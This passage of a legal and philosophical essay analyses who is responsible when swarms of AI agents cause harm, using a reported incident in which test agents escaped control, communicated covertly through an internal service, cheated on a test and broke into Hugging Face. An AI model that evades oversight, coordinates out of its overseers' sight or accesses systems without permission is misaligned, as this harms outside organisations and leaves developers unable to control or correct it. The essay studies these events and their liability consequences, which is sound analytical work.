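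Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, also measure responsibility by how far a choice raises the chance of harm. But they leave out what an agent expects the others to do, partly because they don't want expectations to serve as excuses. We could then score Ash by the most the download could have mattered in any possible case. That score is 1, the maximum, because if exactly one other agent downloads, Ash decides whether the server crashes. But the same reasoning could give the maximum score to one of 700 agents with almost no chance of making a difference. In a related result, Hiller and colleagues find that the conditions they consider for the lowest and highest scores a member can receive are incompatible.

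Another approach starts with the harm and divides responsibility for it among the agents. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. We imagine the agents joining one at a time in every possible order and count how often each one's joining causes the harm. Here, the second agent to join always crashes the server. Each of the three agents is second in two of the six orders, so each gets one third of the responsibility.

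These shares always add up to the whole, even if every agent was certain that the others would act. But they measure contribution, not fault, so an agent that knew the server would crash gets the same third as one that had no idea. If two downloads were enough to crash the server and all 700 agents downloaded, each would get 1/700, which is hardly enough to blame anyone for.

### Blaming the participants or the group

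According to Christopher Kutz's complicity principle, people who intentionally take part in a wrong that others do are accountable for what they all do together, even if their own part made no difference. His best-known example is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which so many crews took part that no single crew made much difference to the city's destruction.

The principle depends on participatory intention. If Ash, Birch and Cedar had agreed to copy the hospital's records together, each would be accountable for the crash, provided the crash counts as part of what they did together. Because they had never been in contact, the principle gives no reason to blame any of them. It works well for agents that accepted assignments in the attack on Hugging Face, but it can't help assign responsibility to sellers that never agreed on anything.

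We could instead say that the three agents are responsible as a group, since together they could have prevented the crash. The usual method is to find the smallest group that could have prevented it, to avoid blaming bystanders. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) adopts this approach and warns against holding too many agents responsible. In the download case, however, any two of the three agents could have saved the server by both holding back. Each agent belongs to two such pairs, so the method identifies all three as responsible. Jiang and Naumov worry that members of a group held responsible will blame one another.

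It also matters whether the members are responsible together or the group itself is responsible. List and Pettit's conditions for a responsible group include the ability to judge and control its own conduct, which three agents that have never been in contact lack as a group.

Pettit gives two further reasons for holding groups responsible. If we blamed only individuals, people could organise themselves so that nobody had to answer for the result. And blaming a group that is not yet fully capable of responsibility can push it to improve, much as parents hold children responsible before they really are. Both reasons make sense for a company, which will still exist next year and can change its rules, but much less sense for a message board whose members stop running within days.

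### Tracing the harm back to people

Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains how such a gap could arise with AI agents. Neither the developer nor the user who wrote the prompt can predict what the agent will do, so it seems unfair to blame either of them. When many agents act together, it also becomes unclear whose agent mattered. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) asks whether responsibility should fall on an agent's owner, the user who triggered it or the organisation that deployed it, and leaves the question open.

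Burgess (2026) argues in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that whoever receives a request or recommendation is responsible for choosing to act on it, because the receiver could have refused. A language model that recommends a break-in is responsible for its answer, the agent that carries out the break-in is responsible for doing so, and the agent's owner has the ultimate responsibility. Burgess adds that negligent policies for running the agents can change how blame is divided. This account fits assignments on a message board, where agents could refuse and occasionally did. However, it risks excusing those who persuaded others, such as the recruiters who talked agents with little budget left into sacrificing their own tasks.

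Tracing works well in the download case if one company runs all three agents. The company could have guaranteed that the server stayed up, for instance by making the agents take turns. It need not have predicted this exact crash, since any sensible operator would know that too many downloads can bring down a server.

But if three clinics each run one agent, tracing only moves the problem from the agents to their owners, because no clinic could have prevented the crash alone. An investigator has to ask whether each clinic was careless in letting its agent make bulk downloads without checking the server's limits. That can be a fault even if one clinic's care would have changed nothing, just as a driver who runs a red light is at fault even if nobody is crossing. The investigator should also look at the hospital, which might have limited the number of downloads.

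The Hugging Face case is like the version with one company, because OpenAI launched the agents and could have stopped them. The argument from unpredictability is also weak there, because OpenAI's staff had known for two weeks that agents were using an internal service as a message board, and the company resumed its tests even after the agents' traffic had knocked that service out. OpenAI could not have predicted which company the agents would attack, but it had good reason to expect more unauthorised communication. Whether it should also have expected a break-in is harder to say, and depends on what it knew about its models' conduct in earlier tests.

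### Whether gaps exist, and whether they matter

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to search for someone to blame, and that existing institutions can cope with the cases that remain. *The Accountability Horizon* calls them deflationists and contrasts them with fatalists such as Matthias, who think nothing can close the responsibility gap.

In 2022, the philosopher Peter Königs argued that those who worry about responsibility gaps have not made clear when such gaps occur. If people are responsible for the risks they take when they use a machine, many supposed gaps disappear, including the one in the download case when a single careless company runs all three agents. He also asked why we should care about the gaps that remain. People suffer harm in storms without anyone being to blame, and we can still help them. Königs considered the fears that gaps will have bad consequences and that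 they will break the moral rules of war, and found neither convincing.

Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for several problems. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing multi-agent systems, uses a list of four gaps from earlier work: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Roughly, these are cases where nobody deserves blame, nobody can explain their part to those affected, nobody answers to the public, or nobody takes on the duty to prevent harm.

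Königs's argument is strongest about blame. If three careful clinics had bad luck, it would be wrong to punish one of them just to have someone to blame. The sepsis experiment is good evidence that the duty to prevent harm matters, because teams did much better when one member was in charge of safety than when nobody was. An investigator who agrees with Königs about blame should still ask whether anyone had the job of watching the swarm.

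Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that a robot's history would disqualify it from moral responsibility even if it had every ability that responsibility requires. They rely on Alfred Mele's account of autonomy, on which people are not autonomous if somebody else engineered their values in a way that bypassed their own control, and they say designers do this to robots. They compare robots with organised groups, whose aims come from the people who set them up, and reach a similar conclusion about collectives.

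People don't choose their upbringing either, but on Mele's account they can usually reflect on the values they grew up with and give some up. OpenAI trained the main model in the attack to be persistent and to work with other agents, and nothing suggests that the agents could have given up those habits by reflecting on them. One agent refused to join, but its judgment that the attack was wrong also came from training.

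If Hakli and Mäkelä are right, an agent's degree of blame or its share of one third only describes its part in causing the harm and does not make the agent deserve anything. The numbers could still help an investigator decide, for example, which agents' owners to question first.

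## Applying laws that require intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. For some of the Act's other offences, a prosecutor must also prove that the hacker meant to cause damage or was reckless about it. In the Hugging Face attack, many agents intended to get in, but there is little sign that any intended damage. If they had been people, a prosecutor could have charged many of them with the access offence. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that AI agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if humans did them.

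The Act applies to "whoever" breaks in. Its definition of a "person" lists individuals, firms and government bodies, and ends with "legal or other entity". A prosecutor could argue that an AI agent is such an entity, but courts usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, which here are humans and organisations that can answer a charge in court. An agent's intent therefore has little legal effect unless some rule attributes it to somebody else. Stan (2026), in *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own*, reported in August that nobody could yet say who is liable when an agent hacks a company without instructions.

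### Conspiracy needs two persons

Conspiracy is the crime of agreeing to commit a crime. The general US federal statute punishes "two or more persons" who conspire, once one of them has taken a step to carry out the plan. Prosecutors rarely have a written agreement, so they usually prove the agreement from what the conspirators did. The conspirators need not all know one another.

Conspiracy law resembles several theories of shared intention but follows none of them. In *Ocasio v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court explained that each conspirator must intend that somebody in the group commit the crime, though he need not intend to commit it himself. This requirement is close to Bratman's first condition, and it excludes a helper who doesn't care whether the crime succeeds. The agreement itself looks more like Gilbert's joint commitment, except that a conspirator can leave without the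 others' permission, which fits Roth's version better. To leave, he must do something that breaks with the plan, such as telling the others or going to the police. A swarm member that promised to help and then silently gave up would remain a conspirator.

If JAN183411, LILY and the agents that took lanes from them had been human, a jury could well have found a conspiracy to break into Hugging Face. The charge fails because none of them is a person. The usual reason for punishing an agreement separately from the crime is that a group is more dangerous than one criminal. That reason applies to the agents too, since they probably achieved more together than any one of them could have alone. Punishing them is harder, because an agent has no money to pay a fine and its run will probably have ended before a trial begins.

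One human among the agents doesn't solve the problem. Federal courts have held that a defendant can't conspire with a government informant alone, since the informant only pretends to agree. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a defendant who himself agreed can be guilty even if his partner was an undercover officer, but he must still have agreed with "another person". A man who orders a swarm to attack a company can be guilty without a co-conspirator, because he commits the attack himself, with the swarm as his tool. Two people who plan such an attack conspire with each other in the ordinary way. Conspiracy law therefore has a gap only where no human shared the plan, as in the Hugging Face case, on the published evidence.

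### Copies that belong to one company

If a legislature decided that AI agents could be parties to a conspiracy, a court would have to decide whether copies of an agent run by one company are separate enough to agree with one another.

US antitrust law sometimes treats separate companies as a single actor that cannot conspire with itself. In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary had tried to keep a new competitor out of the steel-tubing business. The Supreme Court held that the two could not conspire with each other under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, because they had a single economic interest. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the Court explained that the test is whether an agreement brings together independent centres of decision-making. The league's teams had set up one body to license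 their trademarks, but they could still conspire because each team was a separate business with its own interests.

On this approach, ownership matters more than whether the agents are copies. If a retailer runs fifty copies of a model to set prices in its fifty shops, the copies can't form a cartel, however much they negotiate among themselves. But two rival retailers that each run one copy of the same model can't rely on *Copperweld*. Separate runs could still count as separate agents under the test for intention, so a court could accept that the agents had different intentions and still treat them as one firm.

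*Copperweld* doesn't settle the matter for other crimes. Federal appeals courts have generally allowed prosecutors to charge employees of one company with conspiring together, reasoning that two employees who plan a fraud are as dangerous as two strangers who plan one. If the law treated the OpenAI agents as employees, belonging to the same company would not rule out a conspiracy. If it treated them as parts of OpenAI, there would be only one party, and so no conspiracy among them.

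### Whose mind counts as the company's

A company has no mind of its own, so courts and legislatures have had to decide whose state of mind to use. The table compares four approaches.

| Rule | Whose state of mind counts | Theory it resembles | Could an AI agent's state of mind count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee attribution (US federal law) | Any employee or legal agent who acts within the job and at least partly to benefit the company | Individual intention, charged to the company | Not under the ordinary definition of a legal agent |
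| Senior-manager rule (UK) | An individual who plays a significant role in running a substantial part of the organisation | Individual intention, limited to people with a certain role, as in French's decision structure | No |
| Collective knowledge (some US courts) | All employees, with their knowledge added together | A group state of mind, but without the group procedure that List and Pettit describe | Possibly, but only as knowledge |
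| Corporate culture (Australia) | The company, as shown by its attitudes, policies and practices | Group agency | Only as evidence of the company's practices |

In law, an "agent" is someone who acts on behalf of another. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, which many US courts follow, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it and can't be an agent in this sense. So the rule that attributes an employee's intent to the company doesn't cover a program's intent. Even if it did, the attack on Hugging Face would be a hard case, because the AI agents were trying to cheat on OpenAI's own test rather than acting for OpenAI's benefit.

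Britain widened its rule for attributing crimes to companies in 2026. Courts had looked for the company's "directing mind and will", and in large firms even a chief executive might not qualify. Under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June, an organisation commits any offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. The law firm Willkie includes computer misuse and competition offences among those now covered. Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, warns in *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) that a good compliance programme is no defence, and that a company can be guilty even when it is the victim of its manager's crime. When Osborne Clarke published this advice in July 2026, prosecutors had not yet brought a case under an earlier version of the rule, which covered economic crimes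 and had been in force since December 2023.

The definition refers to an "individual", which excludes an AI agent, even one that runs a whole division. The manager must also have personally committed the offence. To commit the British offence of unauthorised access, a person must intend to get into a program or data and know that this is unauthorised. A manager who carelessly allowed a risky test to continue would lack both the intention and the knowledge, and so would the company.

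#### Adding up what employees know

The collective-knowledge doctrine comes closest to dealing with a swarm, because it covers cases where no single person knew enough. In the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer visited the same branch 31 times, each time handing one teller several cheques and leaving with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank had to report cash withdrawals of that size and didn't. The trial judge told the jury that if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew all of it.

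The bank objected that this would convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The appeals court upheld the instruction, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge and should not benefit from doing so. But the crime also required a wilful violation, and the judge didn't allow the jury to infer that from innocent employees taken together. The jury had to find either that one employee had acted wilfully or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference". There was evidence of both. A head teller had knowingly failed to file a report because the man was "a good customer", and other staff had suspected that he was a bookmaker and asked no questions.

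The collective knowledge doctrine therefore combines knowledge but doesn't turn it into intent, and other courts have been wary even of combining it. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil fraud case, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the use of collective knowledge to prove that a company knew its claims for payment were false.

We can apply the doctrine to OpenAI's staff without saying anything about the agents' minds. Under it, if one employee knew that agents were using an internal service as a message board and another knew that the main model had been trained to be persistent, OpenAI knew both. This would help to show that OpenAI knew about a risk, but it wouldn't show that OpenAI knew agents would break into Hugging Face.

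It is harder to decide whether the agents' own knowledge should be added. Suppose a bank replaces tellers A, B and C with three AI agents, each of which handles part of a withdrawal. It would be strange if the bank now knew less than before and could avoid a conviction by automating the counter, so there is good reason to count what agents learn while doing the company's work. But if everything an agent had noticed counted, OpenAI would have known about the attack on 11 July, nine days before its staff connected the intrusion with its agents. Courts already count only what employees learn within the scope of their jobs, and the same limit would help here. Agents that were secretly cheating on a test were arguably outside that scope.

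#### Intent in a company's culture

Australia has a rule that doesn't require a guilty individual. According to the Australian Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, a court must attribute intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. A prosecutor can prove the authorisation or permission from the conduct of the board or a senior manager, or by showing that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. "Corporate culture" includes a policy, rule or practice, either across the company or in the part where the offence took place.

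Bant (2022), in *Catching the corporate conscience*, develops a similar idea that she calls "systems intentionality", which holds that a company's state of mind shows in its systems, policies and practices. On this view, a firm that designs its cancellation process to make customers give up intends them to give up, whoever wrote each step. This approach suits AI better than the rules about individuals do, because a company's agents and the way it supervises them are part of its systems, so an investigator wouldn't have to show that the agents have minds.

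If the rule applied to OpenAI, there would be evidence on both sides. Its instructions limited the agents to a specified flaw. But OpenAI wasn't running the check that would have caught them using another method, and a rule that nobody enforces is weak evidence of a culture of compliance. Staff had also decided to continue the test after the message board was discovered. This could show that the company tolerated unauthorised communication between its agents. To prove that it tolerated unauthorised access to other companies, a prosecutor would need to know how it had responded to any earlier break-ins.

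The case might fail earlier, because a prosecutor also has to prove that the company did the forbidden act. *Division 12*, from the Attorney-General's Department, explains that for most offences a company can do this only through a human agent. A swarm's break-in may therefore not count as the company's act, whatever its culture. The same difficulty affects the rule in the department's *12.4 Negligence*, which lets a court find a company criminally negligent by considering the conduct of several employees together, even if none of them was negligent alone.

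### Price-fixing and parallel prices

In cartel law, large sums of money can depend on whether firms acted together or merely acted alike. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans every "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that unreasonably restrains trade. Rivals break it if they fix prices together, but not if they watch one another and each decide to keep prices high, even if customers pay the same. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court asked whether the parties had "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", a phrase that comes close to summarizing Gilbert's view.

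Plaintiffs look for further evidence that parallel prices come from an agreement, such as an exchange of confidential data or a price rise that would make sense only if the seller expected rivals to follow. The language-model sellers in the pricing experiments would probably escape liability, because they never communicated.

The law is less clear if the agents do communicate. Suppose two shops' pricing agents exchange messages and settle on a price, and neither owner knows. In contract law the owners could be bound, because US statutes allow electronic agents to make a contract even if no human reviewed it. A plaintiff could argue that an agreement that would bind the owners if it were legal is also a "contract" for antitrust purposes. A criminal charge would be much harder to prove, because *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) made intent part of the criminal offence. The owners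 could therefore face a claim for damages but no prosecution.

The European Union's rules are easier to apply to agents, partly because they also cover a "concerted practice", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a full agreement. In the *Eturas* case (2016), the administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined in unless it distanced itself, for example by objecting publicly or reporting the plan to the authorities. Reading the message and saying nothing may therefore be enough, even though silence is a poor sign of readiness to commit under Gilbert's account. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a firm also can't escape liability by arguing that an algorithm set its prices, since the algorithm remains under its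 control.

#### When rivals use the same software

So far the leading disputes have concerned rivals that use the same company's pricing software, rather than independent agents that learn to cooperate. Plaintiffs usually describe a wheel, with the software company as the hub and its customers as the spokes. To prove that the customers conspired with each other, plaintiffs need to show a rim, meaning an agreement that connects the spokes.

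In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential data that it used to advise all of them. A settlement the department proposed in November 2025 would bar RealPage from using rivals' current confidential data to recommend rents, and would let it train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old. Because the case ended in a proposed settlement, the court didn't rule on whether the landlords had agreed with one another.

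Hotel guests in Las Vegas lost a similar case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*. Several hotels had licensed the same pricing software, but at different times, and they were free to reject its recommendations. The trial judge found no plausible agreement among them. In August 2025 a federal appeals court held that the separate licences did not themselves restrain trade.

Two states have passed laws on pricing algorithms. California's, in force since January 2026, covers a "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data. It bans using such an algorithm in a conspiracy and bans coercing others to adopt its prices. It also makes cases easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. Two shops using the same language model to track each other's public prices might fit the definition, but a plaintiff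 would still have to prove an agreement or coercion.

New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to rented homes but goes further. A landlord can break it by knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that performs a "coordinating function", such as collecting several landlords' data and recommending rents to them. The landlord's state of mind about the software largely replaces proof of an agreement. Neither law would have much effect on sellers that use unrelated models and never communicate.

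### The programmer's knowledge in Quoine v B2C2

In a dispute over cryptocurrency trades, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) considered whose knowledge counts when two programs make a deal. Quoine ran an exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program written by B2C2's director, Mr Boonen. He had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, for when the program couldn't get enough market data. The normal price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

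In April 2017 Quoine failed to update some of its systems, and its own program stopped placing orders. With few orders left on the exchange, B2C2's program fell back on the price of 10. Quoine's system then closed two customers' positions automatically and bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. Thirteen trades went through at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

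Quoine argued that the two customers had made a mistake and that B2C2 had known it. Neither side's program could know anything in the ordinary sense, so the majority looked at Boonen, who wrote B2C2's program. It asked whether he had written it knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken person would accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit that. It found that neither was true, because he had included the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority also held that the customers' real mistake was about how reliably the exchange would work, which doesn't undo a contract the way a mistake about its terms can. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract.

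Critics of the trial decision objected that a programmer can't know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet. The majority replied that the programmer only needed to have the general kind of mistake in mind. It also took into account anything that he or whoever was running the program learned before the trades.

Jonathan Mance, the only dissenting judge, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning the facts. That was easy to answer, because Boonen himself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". In Mance's view, computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and people who use them haven't agreed to accept whatever happens when the computers malfunction.

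The majority's approach depends on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. This let the majority infer the programmer's purpose from a trade. The approach doesn't work for a language model, because nobody writes out what the model will do in each situation and the same prompt can lead to different actions. OpenAI's engineers probably had nothing in mind about Hugging Face when they trained the model.

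Two parts of the reasoning are still useful. An investigator can ask whether the people running the agents expected a general kind of misconduct, even if they couldn't predict the target, and can take into account what they learned after the agents had started running. OpenAI's staff learned about the message board two weeks before the attack. But under the Singapore test, it also matters whether they let the program continue so that they could take advantage, and OpenAI had nothing to gain from the break-in. The test was designed for contracts, where someone usually profits from the mistake.

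### Risky agents without intentions

The approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) would avoid most of these difficulties. Ayres and Balkin think AI programs don't have intentions as humans do, and they worry that anyone who uses AI could escape every law that requires intent. When a person's thoughts can't be discovered, the law can already presume an intention, or ignore intentions and hold the person to the standard of how a reasonable person would have behaved.

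Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where a law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, courts would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program had behaved reasonably. Those people would be held responsible. Ayres and Balkin add that replacing a human worker with an AI agent should not generally reduce anyone's duty of care.

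Ayres and Balkin's main argument concerns why the law cares about intent. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for online threats had some understanding of how threatening his messages were, because people might otherwise be afraid to say lawful things. Ayres and Balkin point out that a program has no liberty to protect and won't censor itself out of fear. If it invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, it makes no sense to ask whether it knew the story was false. They would instead treat the program as a badly designed product and ask whether its makers took reasonable care.

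This works well for compensation and less well for punishment. The program can't be frightened into silence or sent to prison, but the engineer can, and the intent requirement exists to protect people like her. A court that convicted her of an intentional crime because her safeguards were unreasonable would be punishing negligence as if it were intent. Ayres and Balkin's examples are defamation and copyright, where the usual result is an order to pay damages.

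Their presumption also erases the difference between intending a result and foreseeing it. An agent that foresaw an outage and didn't care would count as intending it. Tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, already partly erases this difference by treating someone who is substantially certain of a result as having intended it. Substantial certainty is not enough for a crime that requires purpose.

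### The case for treating AI conduct as intentional

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) reply that courts don't need to deny that AI has intentions, because intent in law has never depended only on what is in someone's head. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed a contract to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had looked serious. Companies also have legal intentions without minds. Gervais and Nay therefore think a court can treat an AI agent's actions as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and hold the people or companies behind it responsible, without deciding whether the agent is conscious.

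They support this with two experiments. In the first, an AI agent had to build a server while the researchers caused faults, such as missing software and corrupted files. Over 50 trials it sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal, and it usually tried a new method instead of repeating a failed one. Courts often infer a person's purpose from this kind of persistence. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They reached a deal every time and made up budget limits that were not in their instructions. The coding agent Claude Code ran the experiments and did the first evaluation with little human guidance, so the results need independent checking.

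Gervais and Nay would not convict machines, because they think punishment makes sense only for something we can meaningfully blame. They would instead use the agents' persistence as evidence against people. A company that knows its agents find ways around obstacles can't easily call the result an accident, and one that avoids testing them may be wilfully blind, which courts can treat as knowledge. This proposal is more cautious than Ayres and Balkin's, because a prosecutor would still have to prove that a human was aware of the risk. It fits the Hugging Face case fairly well, since OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, but knowing that an agent is persistent isn't the same as knowing that it will attack another company.

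A bolder reply is to make the agents legal persons. List tentatively argues that some AI systems might one day qualify for limited legal personhood, as companies do. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years, non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace, whereas an AI agent acts for itself and may have no such human behind it.

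That problem could arise without any new law. Gervais and Nay write that several US states already allow an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. Such a company would be a legal person and could be charged with a crime. But if nobody worked there, a court would have no employee whose intent it could attribute to the company, and no senior manager, as the British rule requires. The court would have to acquit the company of any crime that requires intent, look for a human founder who had the necessary state of mind, or count the AI's state of mind. This may be the strongest practical argument for letting an agent's state of mind count in some cases, since otherwise a company could become immune to such laws by getting rid of its staff.

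### From findings to doctrines

The table sets out how far each possible finding about a swarm would get a prosecutor or plaintiff under the laws discussed here.

| Finding | Doctrine it could satisfy | What a court would still need |
|---|---|---|
| A person intended the harm and used the swarm to cause it | Ordinary crimes of intent, and the UK senior-manager rule if that person was a senior manager | Nothing further about the agents' minds |
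| Two or more people intended to use a swarm together | Conspiracy | Proof that they agreed |
| One agent intended the harm | None directly; Ayres and Balkin's presumption could help a civil claim | A rule that charges the agent's intent to a person or company |
| Several agents shared an intention, on Bratman's test or a similar one | Conspiracy, if they were persons | At least two legal persons who agreed |
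| Agents acting for rival firms openly committed themselves to a price | A cartel agreement in a civil case, or a concerted practice in the EU | A ruling that an agent's commitment is its firm's, and proof of human intent for a US criminal charge |
| Agents reached the same result without contact | None, because parallel conduct alone is lawful | Evidence of an agreement |
| Each member knew part of what mattered | Collective knowledge, if the members were employees | Separate proof of wilfulness if the crime requires it |
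| The swarm was a group agent | None, unless it was also a legal person such as a company | Legislation that recognises the swarm |
| A company's policies or practices encouraged or tolerated the harm | Australia's corporate-culture rule | An act by a human that counts as the company's |
| Nobody intended the harm, but someone knew of the risk and ignored it | Crimes that require only recklessness | Proof that this person was aware of that particular kind of risk |

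## Holding someone liable without proving the swarm's intent

Someone harmed by a swarm can avoid most of these problems by suing a company over what the company itself did. Many civil claims depend on whether the company took reasonable care, misled people or sold something unsafe, and a court can decide that without asking whether a program intended the harm.

### California's case against OpenAI

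Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also claims that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that substantially and unreasonably interferes with rights the public shares, such as safety.

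Neither claim requires an intention to cause harm. A business practice can be fraudulent under the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive the public, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict control of its tests while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. Nuisance law requires somewhat more. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a finding of public nuisance against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. Prosecutors had to prove that the companies knew about the danger, but not that they intended to poison anyone.

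Other courts have been less receptive. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, reasoning that nuisance law doesn't cover the sale of lawful products. OpenAI can make a similar argument, but Bonta's complaint is mainly about tests that OpenAI ran itself, which is closer to the older cases about factory smoke.

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws, and he rejects the idea that "rogue" systems were to blame. OpenAI has told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is less damaging than it looks, since it doesn't show how many of the incidents happened before July or how many OpenAI knew about at the time. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its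 AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists earlier cases at RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and at the Wikimedia Foundation. The RubyGems attack is good evidence that the models were capable of such an attack, but weaker evidence that OpenAI's staff had been warned, because it took place in May and came to light only after July.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published since the attack, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misbehaving agents (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

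Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, end the nuisance and give up profits from them. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, adds that he is asking for restitution to people and organisations that lost money, and for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends on what counts as one violation:

| What the court counts | Number | Penalty for one defendant |
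|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each user whom OpenAI misled (invented figure) | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

California courts have often counted the people a business deceived, so the promises about safety could cost OpenAI far more than the attack itself.

### The nonprofit's suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, had sued OpenAI in the same court on 29 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law by "knowingly and without permission" accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing others to access them.

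That law lets the owner of a hacked system sue for damages, but LASST owns none of the systems. It therefore relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice. It still has to show its own loss, and points to dozens of hours its staff diverted to briefing regulators and the public about the attack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), provided the organisation was pursuing an existing mission and not just preparing to sue.

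LASST is asking for an injunction, not damages. Its founder said Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff but wasn't taking action. The suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI calls it "completely without merit".

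The weak point is the word "knowingly". The agents knew that they were breaking into Hugging Face, but OpenAI's staff didn't connect them with the intrusion until a week after it ended. LASST alleges that the agents had reached the internet by 26 May and took control of an internal OpenAI service on 26 June. These allegations suggest that OpenAI should have expected more trouble, but not that it knew agents were inside another company. The injunction LASST wants has the same weakness, because it would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing systems through its agents. If the agents broke in again without any employee knowing, OpenAI could argue that it had obeyed.

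No ruling had been reported in either case by early December 2026. Bonta was still publicising his suit a week after filing it, and The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes his claim that OpenAI "disregarded red flags". Florida had sued OpenAI in June, and on 28 September its attorney general asked a court to stop the company developing models without independent oversight.

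### Negligence

A plaintiff who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell short of it, and that this caused a kind of harm the law compensates. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested a formula for the second step. Skipping a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of that harm. Suppose that sealing off a test environment costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a break-out from 6% to 1%, and that a break-out would cost outsiders $100 million. (These figures are invented.) The precaution is worth 0.05 × $100 million = $5 million, so leaving it out is negligent. The agents' intentions appear nowhere in the formula. Their persistence matters only because it makes a break-out more likely.

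Hand also held that following common practice in an industry does not always protect a company from liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand found the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. So it would not be enough for OpenAI to show that other labs test their models the same way. If every lab has identified the problem, it also becomes harder to call the attack unforeseeable.

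A defendant can also argue that somebody else's later choice caused the harm. This rarely works if the risk of that choice is what made the defendant careless. A kennel that leaves its gate open can't blame the dog for getting out, and a company testing how well agents can hack has reason to expect them to hack something.

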